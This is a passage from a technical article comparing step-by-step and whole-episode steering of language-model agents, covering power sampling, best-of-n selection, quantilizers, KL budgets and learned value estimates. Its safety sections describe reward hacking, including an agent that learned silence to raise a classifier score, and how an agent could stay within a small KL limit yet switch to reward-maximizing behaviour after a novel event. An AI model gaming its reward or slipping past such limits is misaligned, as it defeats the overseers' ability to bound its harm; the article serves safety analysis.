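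The trap rates need more careful interpretation because of how traps are defined. An action counts as a trap if it ranks near the top by local score but leads somewhere much worse than another available action, for example to a region from which the agent can't reach the answer. A single-step agent favors actions with high local scores, so it is bound to take many traps.

The trap rates also cannot describe the same runs as the accuracy figures unless agents often find the right answer by some other route. On WebQSP, the single-step agent chose a trap first 51.8% of the time and recovered from 6.1% of its errors. If those figures held for the whole benchmark, its accuracy could not exceed 51%, but the paper reports single-step accuracies of at least 73.8% there. The trap rates may come from a harder subset of questions, or the models may sometimes know the answer without a valid path. Beam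 search chose more traps than the single-step agent and still answered more questions, which is another reason not to read too much into the trap rates.

Wang and colleagues then tested each method on 200 tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator in which some plausible actions lead to irreversible dead ends. ReAct, which alternates written reasoning with actions, succeeded on 61.3% of tasks, and adding beam search raised this to 66.7%. ReAct with FLARE reached 77.8%.

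The same comparison includes an agent trained by reinforcement learning that thinks before it acts. It reached 77.4%, which differs from FLARE's score by less than half a percentage point. The paper gives no details of how the researchers trained or ran this agent, so its exact score deserves some caution. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that coherent long-range behaviour requires explicit lookahead during the episode. They accept that reinforcement learning can build planning into a model's weights, but object that such a model doesn't revise its earlier commitments as it goes. Even if that's true, it made almost no difference to the success rate on these tasks.

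### Sharpening each token or the whole text

The knowledge-graph experiments compare different search methods, some with different judges. Research on power sampling offers a cleaner comparison because its local and global methods use the same score. That score is the base model's log probability for each token, so neither method needs an external reward.

Power sampling raises the probability of a complete text to a power α (here greater than one). *Low-temperature sampling*, a standard setting in text generators, raises each token's probability to the power α and renormalizes at every step. If a token's reward is the log of its base probability and β is 1/(α − 1), power sampling is whole-episode tilting and low-temperature sampling is immediate-reward tilting.

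*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) gives a two-token example in which power sampling and low-temperature sampling can have opposite effects. A model never writes "aa", writes "ab" with probability 0.40, and writes "ba" and "bb" with probability 0.25 each. (These add up to 0.90, but rescaling them doesn't affect the comparison.) With α = 2, power sampling squares the probability of each complete text, which gives a weight of 0.160 to texts that begin with "a" and 0.125 to texts that begin with "b". Low-temperature sampling squares the probability of the first token, which gives weights of 0.160 and 0.250. After rescaling, power sampling, the global method, raises the probability that "a" comes first from 44% in the base model to 56%, while low-temperature sampling, the local method, lowers it to 39%.

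#### The missing factor

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, rewrite the global rule as the local rule times a factor for what comes next:

$$P_{\mathrm{global}}(x_t)\;\propto\;p(x_t)^{\alpha}\,\zeta(x_t),\qquad \zeta(x_t)=\sum_{y}p(y\mid x_t)^{\alpha}$$

Here x_t is the next token, and the sum runs over every possible completion y of the text. The factor ζ equals exp(V/β), where V is the soft value after the token, so it is another form of the correction for local normalizers. In the two-token example, ζ is 1 after "a", which has only one continuation, and 0.5 after "b", which has two equally likely ones. On the last token nothing remains to complete, so the two rules are the same.

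ζ measures how concentrated the model's probability is, though Ji and colleagues describe it as the quality of future text. Karan and Du work out how strongly power sampling can favor this concentration. Suppose one token has a single possible continuation and another has N equally likely ones. Power sampling favors the first token if its base probability is more than 1/N^(1−1/α) times the second's. With α = 4 and N = 16, that threshold is one-eighth. Low-temperature sampling always favors the token with the higher base probability.

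Concentration helps if the model is more confident when it is right. In an example from Ji and colleagues, a model answering 2 + 2 plans 40% of the time and guesses otherwise. Its answers are correct 95% of the time after planning and 55% of the time after guessing. With α = 4, low-temperature sampling cuts the chance of planning to 16.5%, while power sampling raises it to 55%. Summed over all possible answers, accuracy is 71% for the base model, 74% for low-temperature sampling and 86% for power sampling. Low-temperature sampling still improves accuracy because it makes each guess more likely to be correct, even though it makes the model guess more often.

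#### How large the gap is on benchmarks

Computing ζ exactly would require summing over too many texts to be feasible. Karan and Du instead draft a text, pick a random position, regenerate everything after it, and accept or reject the new version according to its probability. Repeating this brings the text closer to a true power sample, but uses about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary generation on maths problems. They tested three small models on MATH500 (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). Each cell gives accuracy in percent for the base model, low-temperature sampling and power sampling, in that order.

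| Model | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 / 62.8 / 70.6 | 32.9 / 52.4 / 62.2 | 27.8 / 30.3 / 31.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 / 69.0 / 74.8 | 32.9 / 51.2 / 57.3 | 27.8 / 35.3 / 38.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 40.0 / 47.8 / 50.8 | 21.3 / 58.5 / 73.2 | 27.3 / 29.3 / 36.4 |

In eight of the nine cells, low-temperature sampling achieves 62% to 77% of power sampling's improvement over the base model. The exception is Phi-3.5-mini on GPQA, where it achieves 22%. The local rule therefore usually loses 23% to 38% of the gain, which is serious but far from the total failure in Wang and colleagues' propositions.

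Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a paper also titled *Reasoning with Sampling*, repeated the comparison with five models and averaged over many runs. They found a smaller gap on some tasks, partly because low-temperature sampling did better than in the original experiments. On HumanEval with Qwen2.5-7B, low-temperature sampling scored 64.3% and Karan and Du's sampler scored 66.8%. That lead of 2.5 points compares with 9.8 in the original paper. On GPQA, Karan and Du's sampler scored slightly below low-temperature sampling for four of the five models.

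Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu then improved the sampler. They noticed that a random position usually falls in the middle of a routine calculation, so regenerating from there changes only details. Their version restarts where the model's uncertainty about the next token has just risen sharply. It beat low-temperature sampling by 2.4 to 10.7 points on MATH500 and by 0.3 to 2.4 points on GPQA. It also raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the harder 2026 AIME mathematics competition from 6.4% to 13.1%.

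Extra computation explains some of the sampler's advantage over a single low-temperature sample, but probably not all of it. The researchers also used low-temperature sampling to generate several answers within the same token budget and kept the one with the highest probability under the model. Their sampler still scored higher in five of six comparisons.

Ji and colleagues estimate ζ directly. For each of eight candidate tokens, their method generates eight continuations and uses the continuations' probabilities to adjust the local rule. It runs up to ten times faster than Karan and Du's sampler. On Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model, it scored 74.8% on MATH500 and 79.3% on HumanEval, compared with 68.2% and 50.7% for low-temperature sampling.

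*Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo et al., 2026) recovers much of the loss without simulating future tokens. It generates several texts in parallel by low-temperature sampling and weights each one by the product of its local normalizers, which restores exactly what normalizing at every token removed. Periodically, it copies texts with high weights and discards those with low weights. The low-weight texts have passed through more points where the model was unsure. With Qwen2.5-7B, this method raised accuracy on MATH500 from 62.8% to 71.5% and took 1.6 times as long as ordinary generation.

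They also prove that low-temperature sampling is the best starting point for this method among rules that use only the text so far, because it keeps the weights as even as possible at each step. Low-temperature sampling is therefore a good way to propose texts, though without the method's correction it gives the wrong distribution. Like rejection sampling, the method works only while the agent can still discard runs.

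For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, all four papers report a gap of 8 to 10 points between local and global sampling. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because three of them report the same two baseline scores, one for the base model and one for low-temperature sampling. Only Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu's baselines clearly come from separate runs.

A better approximation to the global target doesn't guarantee better answers, because the score measures the model's confidence rather than correctness. Ji and colleagues report that DeepSeek-Math-7B reached 43.0% accuracy on GPQA with low-temperature sampling and 36.4% with their own method. But on a version of that model already trained with reinforcement learning, low-temperature sampling reduced MATH500 accuracy from 49.2% to 41.2%, while their method raised it slightly, to 50.2%.

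These tests also favor the local rule in one respect, because every token has its own reward for low-temperature sampling to act on.

### When the loss is small and when it is large

For a tilt that is weak over the whole episode, a simple formula gives the share of the available improvement that immediate-reward tilting loses. Let r̄(s) be the average immediate reward that the base policy earns in situation s. When β is large, the local normalizer in s is close to exp(r̄(s)/β). Dividing by it at every step therefore subtracts the sum of these averages from the episode's total reward R. In a deterministic environment this gives

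$$\text{share lost}\;\approx\;\frac{\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\sum_t \bar r(s_t)\right)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

with both variances taken over episodes of the base policy. The numerator measures how much episodes differ in the situations they pass through. If every episode offers equally good options along the way, it is zero and nothing is lost.

The loss can depend heavily on when rewards arrive. Suppose an agent makes 100 independent choices, each equally likely to be good or bad, and each good choice is worth 1. If it receives each reward immediately, r̄ is always 0.5 and the loss is zero. If it receives the same total after the last choice, the loss is 99%, because the tilt can influence only that choice. A coding agent that gets a useful test result after each edit is closer to the first case, and one that learns only at the end whether its program works is closer to the second.

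If the reward is only delayed, the tilted agent makes its early choices as the base policy would, but it chooses worse than the base policy if a small immediate reward draws it away from a larger later one. For example, if the ticket agent earns 1 for paying at once and 10 for getting a valid ticket after opening the calendar, the formula gives a loss of 123%, which means the tilted agent does worse than the base policy under the objective that includes the KL penalty.

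A stronger tilt can also make the loss larger. In the quick/prepare example, a very weak tilt loses about 47% of the available improvement, while the tilt at β = 1 loses more than 99%. An agent that always takes the higher immediate reward would choose "quick" and earn 1, less than the base policy's 1.25.

Immediate-reward tilting does especially badly when preparation has negative reward, because it makes each preparatory step less likely. Suppose an agent must take five steps with a reward of −1 each before it automatically receives a reward of 12. At each step it can instead stop, which gives a reward of 0, and the base policy stops half the time. The base policy completes the preparation in 3.1% of episodes. With β = 1, immediate-reward tilting reduces this to 0.14%, while whole-episode tilting raises it to 98%.

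A mistake does less damage if the agent can reverse it. Suppose one action leads to a worse state than another, but the agent can get from the worse state to the better one at a cost of c, and the base policy takes that way back with probability q. As long as the episode leaves enough time for the detour, immediate-reward tilting can understate the odds of the better action by a factor of at most

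$$\frac{e^{c/\beta}}{q}$$

With a cost of 0.1, an even chance of going back (q = 0.5) and β = 1, the factor is at most 2.2. If the action is irreversible, q is zero and the factor has no upper limit. Correcting a field in an unsubmitted form is easy and common, but a non-refundable payment may be impossible to undo.

Even in a long episode, few choices may carry this risk. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu regenerated solutions to maths problems from different positions, 16 times from each. The share of distinct final answers was 63% where the model's uncertainty had jumped most, compared with 47% where it had hardly risen or had fallen. The difference is moderate, but it fits Wang and colleagues' finding that correcting the first action was enough to make the different agents perform equally well. A developer who can identify such decisions in advance could use lookahead for them and keep the local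 rule, which takes less compute, for the rest.

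## How strong can many mild choices become over an episode?

A tilt that barely changes any single choice can greatly change the odds of a particular episode, because the agent applies it again at every step. Steering multiplies the probability of an episode by the ratio of tilted to base probability at each step, so the logs of these ratios add up:

$$\ln\frac{P(\tau)}{P_0(\tau)}=\sum_t \ln\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

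The environment's own probabilities cancel, since steering doesn't change them. Averaging both sides over the tilted agent's episodes gives the KL divergence of the whole episode:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)=\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

KL divergence therefore adds up over steps, while probability ratios multiply.

### Twenty steps that must all go right

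Suppose a goal requires 20 steps to go right, and the base policy gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. It reaches the goal with probability 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. A tilt that raises each step's probability from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the chance of success to 0.8²⁰, or 1.2%. Success becomes 1.6²⁰, or about 12,000, times as likely, so the optimization power towards this goal is 9.4 nats. If right actions score 1 and wrong ones score 0, a β of 0.72 produces this tilt.

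The KL divergence is 0.193 nats per step, or 3.9 nats over the episode. It is smaller than the optimization power because it averages over all of the tilted agent's episodes, almost 99% of which still fail. A typical tilted episode has 16 right steps and four wrong ones.

The same tilt looks much stronger if the task tolerates mistakes. If 15 right steps out of 20 are enough, the base policy succeeds in 2.1% of episodes and the tilted agent in 80%. Small changes also matter a lot when an agent is already fairly reliable. If all 100 steps in an episode must go right, raising each step's chance of success from 95% to 99% raises the episode's chance from 0.6% to 37%.

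Many tasks reward each right step rather than a single success. If an agent makes 100 independent choices and a tilt raises the probability of each right one from 0.5 to 0.6, the average number of right steps rises from 50 to 60, a shift of two standard deviations of the base policy's results. The base policy gets 60 or more right in fewer than 3% of its episodes. Over 10,000 steps, the same tilt shifts the average by 20 standard deviations, which the base policy would essentially never match by chance.

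The square-root limit on reward gains applies here too. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proves it for base policies whose extreme rewards are at least as rare as under a normal distribution, and puts the ceiling at

$$\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

where σ² measures the spread of the base policy's rewards. In the 100-step example, σ² is 25 and the KL divergence is 2.01 nats, so the limit is 10.03 and the actual gain is 10. A mild tilt at every step thus gains almost as much as any method could with the same total KL divergence. Mroueh notes that a better algorithm cannot raise this ceiling. Only a base policy with more frequent extreme rewards can.

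### Choosing the best of four, fifty times

Best-of-n produces larger effects from a procedure that seems just as modest. Suppose an agent drafts four candidates at each of 50 steps and keeps the one with the highest score. To find how far one such choice moves the agent, rank every possible candidate by score and let u be the share of the base policy's probability that lies below a given candidate. A random candidate has a u spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n has density nuⁿ⁻¹, and the KL divergence between the two distributions is

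$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\ln\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

For n = 4 this is 0.636 nats. Fifty steps add up to 31.8 nats, for a total of 200 candidates.

An agent that drafts N complete episodes and keeps the best one would need an N of about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ to move as far, from solving ln N − (N − 1)/N = 31.8. Generating 200 one-step candidates produces about as much material as generating four complete episodes, but choosing the best of four complete episodes moves the agent by only 0.636 nats.

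*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) explains the gap for rewards that add up over a text. The total reward of a long text tends to be close to the average, so finding a candidate well above it takes a number of samples that grows exponentially with length. Exact tilting avoids this problem, because tilting each symbol is equivalent to tilting the whole text when the symbols are independent, as in the string of zeros and ones.

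#### When the formula holds

Mroueh shows that the best-of-n formula, which earlier work often treated as exact, is generally an upper bound. It is exact if every possible output has a different score and the scores vary continuously. The bound still holds for a finite number of outputs, and it can hold when outputs share scores, provided that selection doesn't change the relative probabilities of equally scored outputs. Adding up the bounds over 50 steps also requires drawing new, independent candidates from the base policy at each step.

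These conditions matter for an agent that picks from a short menu of actions. With two equally likely options, best-of-4 picks the better one with probability 0.9375, since it fails only when all four candidates are the worse one. The true KL divergence is 0.459 nats, so 50 such steps give 23.0 nats instead of 31.8. If all the options have the same score, the action probabilities don't change. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives another bound that uses the base probability of the chosen output. That bound is small when the base policy almost always produces the same output, however large n is.

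Repeated selection has a large effect even with only two options per step. If each right choice is worth 1 point, best-of-4 at every step scores an average of 46.9 out of 50. Picking the best of four complete episodes scores about 28.6 on average, compared with 25 for the base policy.

#### Selection by blocks in language models

Experiments with text generators show the same advantage. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) describes a method that drafts K continuations of a fixed length, keeps the one that a learned scorer rates highest, and repeats from there. With a much smaller K, this method reaches rewards similar to those from best-of-K on complete answers. However, the scorer rates unfinished text by predicting the finished answer's reward, so the result does not show that scores based only on immediate reward would do as well.

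*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports how far a similar method can move a model. The method selects blocks of 16 tokens to raise the reward on whichever of several objectives is doing worst.

| Candidates per block | Upper bound on KL (nats) | Reward on the worst objective |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 9.4 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 18.1 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 27.7 | 1.27 |

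The bounds correspond to about 15 blocks per answer. With two candidates per block, the total bound is almost 3 nats. The reward grows much more slowly than the bound.

### When the scores point the wrong way

The tilt makes the agent more likely to choose high-scoring actions at each step. This helps with a distant goal only if the score carries information about that goal, so the arithmetic above does not show that mild choices serve a distant goal.

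If the score favors the wrong action at some steps of the goal that needs 20 right steps, the tilt lowers the probability of the right action at those steps from 0.5 to 0.2. It still raises that probability to 0.8 at the other steps. The KL divergence is 3.9 nats in every row below.

| Steps at which the score favors the right action | Chance of success, relative to the base policy | Optimization power towards the goal (nats) |
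|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12,000 times | +9.4 |
| 16 | 47 times | +3.9 |
| 14 | 3.0 times | +1.1 |
| 13 | 0.74 times | −0.3 |
| 10 | 0.012 times | −4.5 |

A score that is right at 13 of the 20 steps makes success less likely than using no score, because one wrong action is enough to fail and a wrong score cuts the chance of the right action by a larger factor than a right score raises it. With a weaker tilt, which gives the right action a probability of 0.6 when the score is right and 0.4 when it is wrong, the break-even point falls from just over 13 steps to about 11.

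How well immediate-reward tilting serves a long-range goal depends on whether immediate rewards coincide with progress toward it. In the ticket example they don't, so giving the agent more candidates per step only makes it more likely to pay before checking the calendar.

### Does a limit on each step limit harm over the episode?

The same multiplication affects safety. A developer who suspects that the score leaves something out may decide to keep every choice close to the base policy. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit MIRI, proposed a precise way to do this called *quantilization*, which MIRI's announcement *New paper* (2015) describes. A *quantilizer* ranks the base policy's actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 0.1, it draws from the best tenth. With q = 1, it copies the base policy, and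 as q approaches zero, it comes to always take the top-scoring action available to the base policy.

The guarantee follows from a short calculation. Within the top fraction, the quantilizer divides each action's base probability by q so that the total is one. It gives every other action zero probability. No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If C(a) is a hidden cost that is never negative, the expected cost satisfies

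$$\sum_a Q(a)\,C(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,C(a)$$

where Q is the quantilizer's distribution. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most 10 times the base policy's expected cost, and one with q = 0.01 at most 100 times. The developer doesn't need to know what the cost is. It reaches the limit when all the costly actions are in the top fraction, which could happen if the score rewards the very thing that does harm.

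This argument works only if cost is never negative. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, treats the designer's real aims as the explicit score plus a part left unwritten. The guarantee still holds if the good this unwritten part can do is bounded, even if the harm is not. If both are unbounded, the base policy's average may look acceptable only because huge hidden benefits cancel huge hidden harms. A quantilizer could then select the harms and leave out the benefits, so copying the base policy gives the best guarantee.

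#### One step or twenty

Suppose a quantilizer with q = 0.5 acts at each of 20 steps. At each step it can at most double an action's probability, so it can multiply the probability of a complete episode by up to 2²⁰, about a million. In general, the worst case for T dependent steps is a factor of (1/q)ᵀ.

An agent can reach this worst case. For example, harm might occur only after a particular sequence of 20 actions, each with a base probability of 0.5 and each in the top half by score. The base policy would then cause harm in about one episode in a million, while the quantilizer would cause it every time, even though none of its individual choices would be unusual under the base policy.

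The result is very different if costs add up and earlier actions do not affect later situations or costs. The expected cost at each step is then at most twice its base value, so the total is too, whether the episode has 20 steps or 2,000. The requirement that earlier actions have no later effects is similar to the condition that made immediate-reward tilting match whole-episode tilting. Writing twenty unrelated product descriptions comes close to meeting it, but running twenty commands on the same server does not, because an early command can make a later, otherwise harmless one destructive.

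Some harms lie between these cases. If a harm depends on only three of the 20 choices, and the others don't affect those three, its probability can rise by a factor of at most 8. But a developer rarely knows in advance how many choices a harm depends on. To keep the increase to a factor of at most 2 over 20 dependent steps without knowing this, the developer would have to set q to 0.966. That removes only the worst 3.4% of actions at each step, so the agent would differ little from the base policy.

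#### Quantilizing the whole episode

A developer can avoid the multiplication by ranking complete episodes instead of single actions. Picking at random from the best half of episodes at most doubles the expected harm, no matter how the steps depend on each other. Like rejection sampling, though, this requires either complete runs that the developer can discard or a model that predicts such runs.

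The drawback of quantilizing complete episodes is weak optimization. Suppose an episode has 20 independent steps, each with two equally likely options, and each right choice scores 1. Quantilizing each step at q = 0.5 gets all 20 right. Quantilizing complete episodes at the same q gets an average of only 11.8, because a typical episode in the top half is barely better than average. To match the step-by-step result, the developer would have to keep only the best one in a million episodes, and the bound on harm would again be a factor of a million. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and this example shows one way that can happen.

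Carey tested whole-episode quantilization in three simple environments by training agents to imitate the best-scoring share of human demonstrations. In each environment, the explicit score differed from the real objective. In the hopping task, for example, the agent was rewarded for leaning forward but was supposed to hop forward. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the score in all three environments, and the quantilizers did better on the real objective. However, only the quantilizer that used the top 1% of demonstrations in the hopping task clearly did better than plain imitation. In the other two environments, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Because the agents only approximated true quantilizers, these results test the general idea of quantilization more than they test the theorem.

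#### Limiting the situations an agent reaches

Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilization to sequential decisions by limiting how often an agent reaches each situation. Her version applies to a finite Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. Let Z_π(s) be the share of time that a policy π spends in state s, with later steps counting for less. The policy should maximize

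$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]-\eta\,\max_s\frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_{\pi_0}(s)}$$

where η sets the weight on caution. The reasoning follows the one-step case. Suppose a hidden, non-negative penalty belongs to each state and the base policy incurs at most 1 unit of it on average. An agent that visits no state more than ten times as often as the base policy then incurs at most 10 units.

This objective penalizes the agent in the 20-action trap for making the harmful final state a million times more common, even though each action passes a step-by-step check. The agent may need to randomize its choices, since always taking the same path can make some states far too frequent.

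Kosoy (2018) shows in *Computing an exact quantilal policy* that a computer can find such a policy in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. But the problem is very large for a language agent, because its state includes everything it has read and written, so the number of possible states grows exponentially with the length of the episode. The method also needs the environment's transition probabilities, as does the corrected recursion for luck.

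*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers some evidence that limiting states works better than limiting actions. It trained agents on flawed rewards in five environments and compared penalties on changes in action probabilities with penalties on changes in the states agents visited and the actions they took there. The state-based penalties consistently prevented more reward hacking, in which agents exploit flaws in the reward. In a simulation of blood-sugar control, for example, such a penalty directly limits how far patients' glucose levels can move from their levels under the base policy.

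### A small budget for the whole episode

Developers of language models limit KL divergence from the base policy more often than they use quantilizers. A limit on the total divergence over an episode prevents small shifts from adding up indefinitely, but even a modest limit can allow outcomes that the base policy almost never produces. Making an outcome with base probability p certain requires ln(1/p) nats, so 10 nats are enough to guarantee something the base policy does once in 22,000 episodes, and 20 nats are enough for something it does once in 485 million.

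KL divergence is also an average, so a KL budget limits the probability of rare disasters less tightly than a quantilizer does. With a budget of 10 nats, an agent could raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion outcome to about 52%. A quantilizer over complete episodes that also moves 10 nats from the base policy has q = e⁻¹⁰, so it could raise that probability to at most about one in 45,000.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that the problem is worse when the base policy is a prediction of what trusted people would do. In a new situation, a careful predictor must give some probability to actions those people would never take, because it has no data on how they act there. An agent that seeks reward can exploit that probability.

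#### How one switch can pay for a whole episode

Their theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor whose hypotheses include every computable explanation of past behavior, with more weight on shorter programs. For any program that has predicted the trusted people well so far, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until some simple event happens for the first time, such as an email from a new kind of sender. From then on, it predicts reward-maximizing actions. Both programs fit the past data equally well. If the second needs 100 extra bits of code, the predictor gives it at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ as much weight as the first.

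An agent that switches to maximizing reward after the event incurs the penalty for that weight only once, and it is at most 100 × ln 2, or about 69 nats, over the whole remaining episode. Further steps add almost nothing because the second program already predicts everything the agent does after the switch. Over 10,000 actions, 69 nats averages 0.007 nats per action.

According to the theorem, after any unprecedented event, some policy comes as close as desired to the highest achievable value, and the limit on its KL divergence from the predictor depends only on the lengths of three programs. One computes the agent's utility function, another recognizes the event, and the third computes a number needed to set the target. The limit does not depend on the length of the episode. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that are still unprecedented, and Cohen and colleagues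 prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining one grows extremely slowly.

By the same argument, an agent can have a small KL divergence from the predictor and still do things that trusted people would never do, even if the predictor gives high probability to everything those people do. This is possible because KL divergences do not combine like ordinary distances.

#### Silence as a strategy

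To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral was the base policy and also wrote the student's replies. The agent received more reward when a separate classifier rated those replies more positive. Each transcript ended at 256 tokens, and the researchers enforced a total KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats.

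With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. This usually led the student to say nothing too, and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5, which was apparently better than the agent could reliably get by talking. The agent used most of the nats in the first few exchanges, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the agent also moved towards silence but did not always achieve it. GPT-3.5-turbo judged the untrained model's transcripts better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and better than the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

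A budget of 20 nats spread over 256 tokens is under 0.08 nats per token, less than the 0.111 nats for the single mild choice in the ticket example. When the researchers also lengthened the conversations while keeping the total budget fixed, the average KL divergence per token fell, but empty responses remained about as common under the 10-nat budget and became more common under the 20-nat budget. They therefore advise developers to watch the total KL divergence instead of the amount per token.

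These results support only part of the theory. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their ideal predictor is unrealistic and that current models and training are too weak to show the predicted failure in full. The silent teacher found a simple behavior that the base model would continue, but the simplicity of silence did not come from its maximizing reward, which is the link the theorem relies on for more dangerous cases. The theorem also requires that near-maximal reward be harmful and that the agent be able to find a policy that achieves it.

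The experiment also doesn't show that tilting toward immediate reward leads to the same result. Its agent learned from total reward with no discount for delay, so training could favor giving up some reward early to get more later. A myopic score favors the first move away from normal behavior only if that move scores well by itself. The result applies more directly to agents whose scores or training take the rest of the episode into account.

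#### Changing the base policy or limiting the agent

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious base policy, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the trusted people assigns to it. These probabilities may add up to less than one, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. If the true model of those people is among the plausible ones, an agent within a given KL budget of this base policy is also within that budget of the people, so it still cannot take an action they would never take.

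No one yet has a practical way to compute such a policy, and the researchers could not test it. They also accept that an agent following it would sometimes stop to ask for help, and that the policy could limit what a very capable agent achieves.

To limit optimization, someone must also decide how much of it is safe. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the right strength for a KL penalty is hard to judge, particularly if the overseer can't detect reward hacking. Choosing the fraction q for a quantilizer poses the same difficulty, and quantilizers also need a suitable base distribution.

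*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives Google DeepMind's assessment of quantilizers and of *satisficers*, which take the first action above some threshold. Both restrict planning and execution uniformly, even where strong optimization would be harmless, so Shah, Irpan and colleagues expect a significant loss of performance and doubt that the safety benefit would justify it. They see more promise in myopic training with an overseer's approval, as in MONA.

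This assessment is a forecast, and Shah and colleagues note that most methods of limiting optimization remain untested in frontier systems. It fits the arithmetic for complete episodes, where the number of right steps rose only from 10 to 11.8 out of 20 under a limit strict enough to keep harm within a factor of two. The case against a per-step limit is less clear for separate tasks whose harms add up, because all 20 steps could then go right within the same factor of two.

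## Can a learned estimate of future value make a one-step rule far-sighted?

An agent with exact soft values can pursue long-range goals by comparing only its next options, but nobody has them for a language model. Developers instead train a second model to estimate future value. How far-sighted the agent becomes depends on what this model estimates, how accurate it is, and how its errors combine over an episode.

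### Learning the score from finished episodes

Suppose a developer wants to guide a model through maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The base policy writes many complete solutions, and the developer records whether each one is correct. The developer can cut each solution off at many points, and each cut gives one training example. The input is the text up to that point, and the target is the solution's final reward.

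Rohatgi and colleagues describe how a developer can fit a predictor to such examples by minimizing squared error. With enough data, the predictor learns the average reward that the base policy gets from each partial solution. To learn the soft value instead, the developer uses exp(reward/β) as the target and takes β times the log of the prediction. As the agent writes, the predictor scores the text so far with each candidate token or block added, and the agent tilts its choice toward candidates with higher scores. An overseer's judgement can replace the predictor, as in MONA.

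Zhou and colleagues' method, Q♯, changes this recipe in two ways. Its predictor outputs the whole distribution of future rewards, so they can compute the soft value for any β without retraining. They also collect examples from the guided agent, because a predictor trained only on the base policy's solutions may be inaccurate in situations that policy rarely reaches. The guided agent starts each solution, and the base policy takes over at a random point and finishes it. The base policy has to finish because the soft value depends on the rewards that policy would go on to receive. The researchers then retrain the predictor on the results. A second round of collection and retraining raised accuracy on validation problems by about one percentage point.

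#### Scoring unfinished text with a model of finished text

Standard training from human preferences does not directly constrain how a reward model rates unfinished answers, which matters if a developer wants to use the model to rate them. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) explains that in this training, people compare complete responses and the learned reward applies only at the final token.

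If the reward model rates a partial text as though it ended there, the rating is at best the reward earned so far, so tilting on it is immediate-reward tilting. A solution that begins by defining variables would look, at that point, like an answer with no result.

Explicit rules have the same weakness. Rohatgi and colleagues report that the main method for making text obey a rule is to check each partial text and delete the options that break the rule. If the rule forbids the letter "e", every opening passes until an "e" appears. Suppose the base policy avoids the letter in 90% of the completions of one opening and 10% of the completions of another. The check gives both openings the same score, although the first is nine times as likely to succeed.

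### Average, soft and best achievable value

"Future value" can mean the average reward the base policy would get, the soft value, or the best reward that any sequence of choices could achieve. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which these three definitions lead to very different behavior. Going left earns a certain reward of 0.1. Going right leads to a second choice, where the base policy picks a reward of 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. Suppose the base policy goes left or right with equal probability.

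Going right has an average value of 0.05, less than the 0.1 for going left, but its best achievable value is 1. Its soft value is 0.33 at β = 0.25 and 0.97 at β = 0.01. The table gives the expected reward when the agent tilts its first choice on each kind of value. The agent always tilts its second choice on the actual rewards.

| β | Average value | Soft value | Best achievable value |
|---|---|---|---|
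| 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With average values, a stronger tilt makes the result worse. The agent becomes better at finding the reward of 1 after going right, but it goes right less often because the score is calculated as if the base policy will make the second choice. Zhou and colleagues prove that this agent always goes left as β approaches zero.

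Tilting on the best achievable value earns the most reward at β = 0.25, but that value doesn't reflect how hard the reward is for the base policy to find. The agent goes right 97% of the time and then misses the reward in about a quarter of those cases. After subtracting the KL penalty, its score is 0.177, compared with 0.237 for the soft value and 0.200 for the average value.

The difference also affects how strongly the agent reacts to good and bad prospects. Suppose the reward is 0 or 1, β is 0.1, and one option is twice as likely to succeed as another. Tilting on soft values roughly doubles the odds of choosing the better option, whether the chances are 1% and 2% or 25% and 50%. Tilting on average values multiplies the odds by only 1.1 in the first case and by 12 in the second, so it barely favors the better option on hard problems and strongly favors it on easier ones.

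#### Always taking the highest soft value

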